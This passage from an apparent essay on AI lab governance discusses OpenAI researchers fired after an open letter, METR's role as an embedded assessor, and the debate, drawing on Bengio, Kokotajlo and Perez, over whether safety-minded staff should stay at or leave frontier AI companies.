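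Wang wanted her former colleagues to respond together, and wrote that she feared others would follow "unless the employees take a stand now". She was asking for the kind of solidarity Altman had received three years earlier, and the researchers ended their letter with his supporters' slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Their colleagues would have found it much harder to act this time, because three researchers accused of mishandling information could not offer what the staff had in 2023. Executives' names were at the top of that letter, a company had offered to hire all the staff, and a pending share sale gave even uninterested employees a reason to join in.

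They had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That does not seem to have happened. In mid-November the company announced agreements with four embedded outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Because they work for other organizations, they do not have to worry about OpenAI equity or an OpenAI manager's opinion, two of the pressures on the people who signed in 2023.

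### Staying or leaving

On the day the three researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave safety-minded employees different advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Two years earlier, he had supported the right-to-warn letter, which aimed to protect people who spoke up from inside.

Kokotajlo's experience supports him. He told Goldman that he regretted not leaving sooner and that people who focused on AGI safety had been "increasingly marginalized". He had once urged Altman to "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. A researcher in that position gives the company credibility but has very little influence over it. Her presence may also reassure colleagues and customers who would otherwise be more worried.

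But Kokotajlo also thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, and he encouraged his former colleagues to keep pushing for transparency from the inside. When Leike left, he told OpenAI's employees that they could bring about the cultural change it needed and that "I am counting on you." Even after OpenAI had fired them, Korbak and colleagues urged the remaining staff to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". Their main reason was that safety staff see the risks before anyone else does.

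People who have stayed tend to base their case on the race between companies. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote beside his name on the petition that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". If he is right, a team that resigned would leave the next set of risks to whoever remained. Gao's argument supports the same conclusion, because if no company will stop on its own, one researcher's resignation won't stop the race either. Neither man was replying to Bengio, who wrote more than two months later. Both have an interest in believing that their jobs are worth doing, though that doesn't make them wrong.

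Safety staff seem to have grown more doubtful of their employers since the letter. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

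If those doubts are as common as Axios suggests, Bengio's advice could make things worse when people follow it one at a time. The most worried would leave first, as they appear to have done in 2024, and the companies would carry on with less worried staff. In 2023 OpenAI had too few long-term safety researchers for their resignations alone to force the board or Altman to do anything. A joint threat by the 394 people who signed the petition would be much harder to ignore, because they include the chief scientist and the chief research officer. But those two also help run the company, so the safety staff would first have to persuade some of the managers they were trying to restrain.
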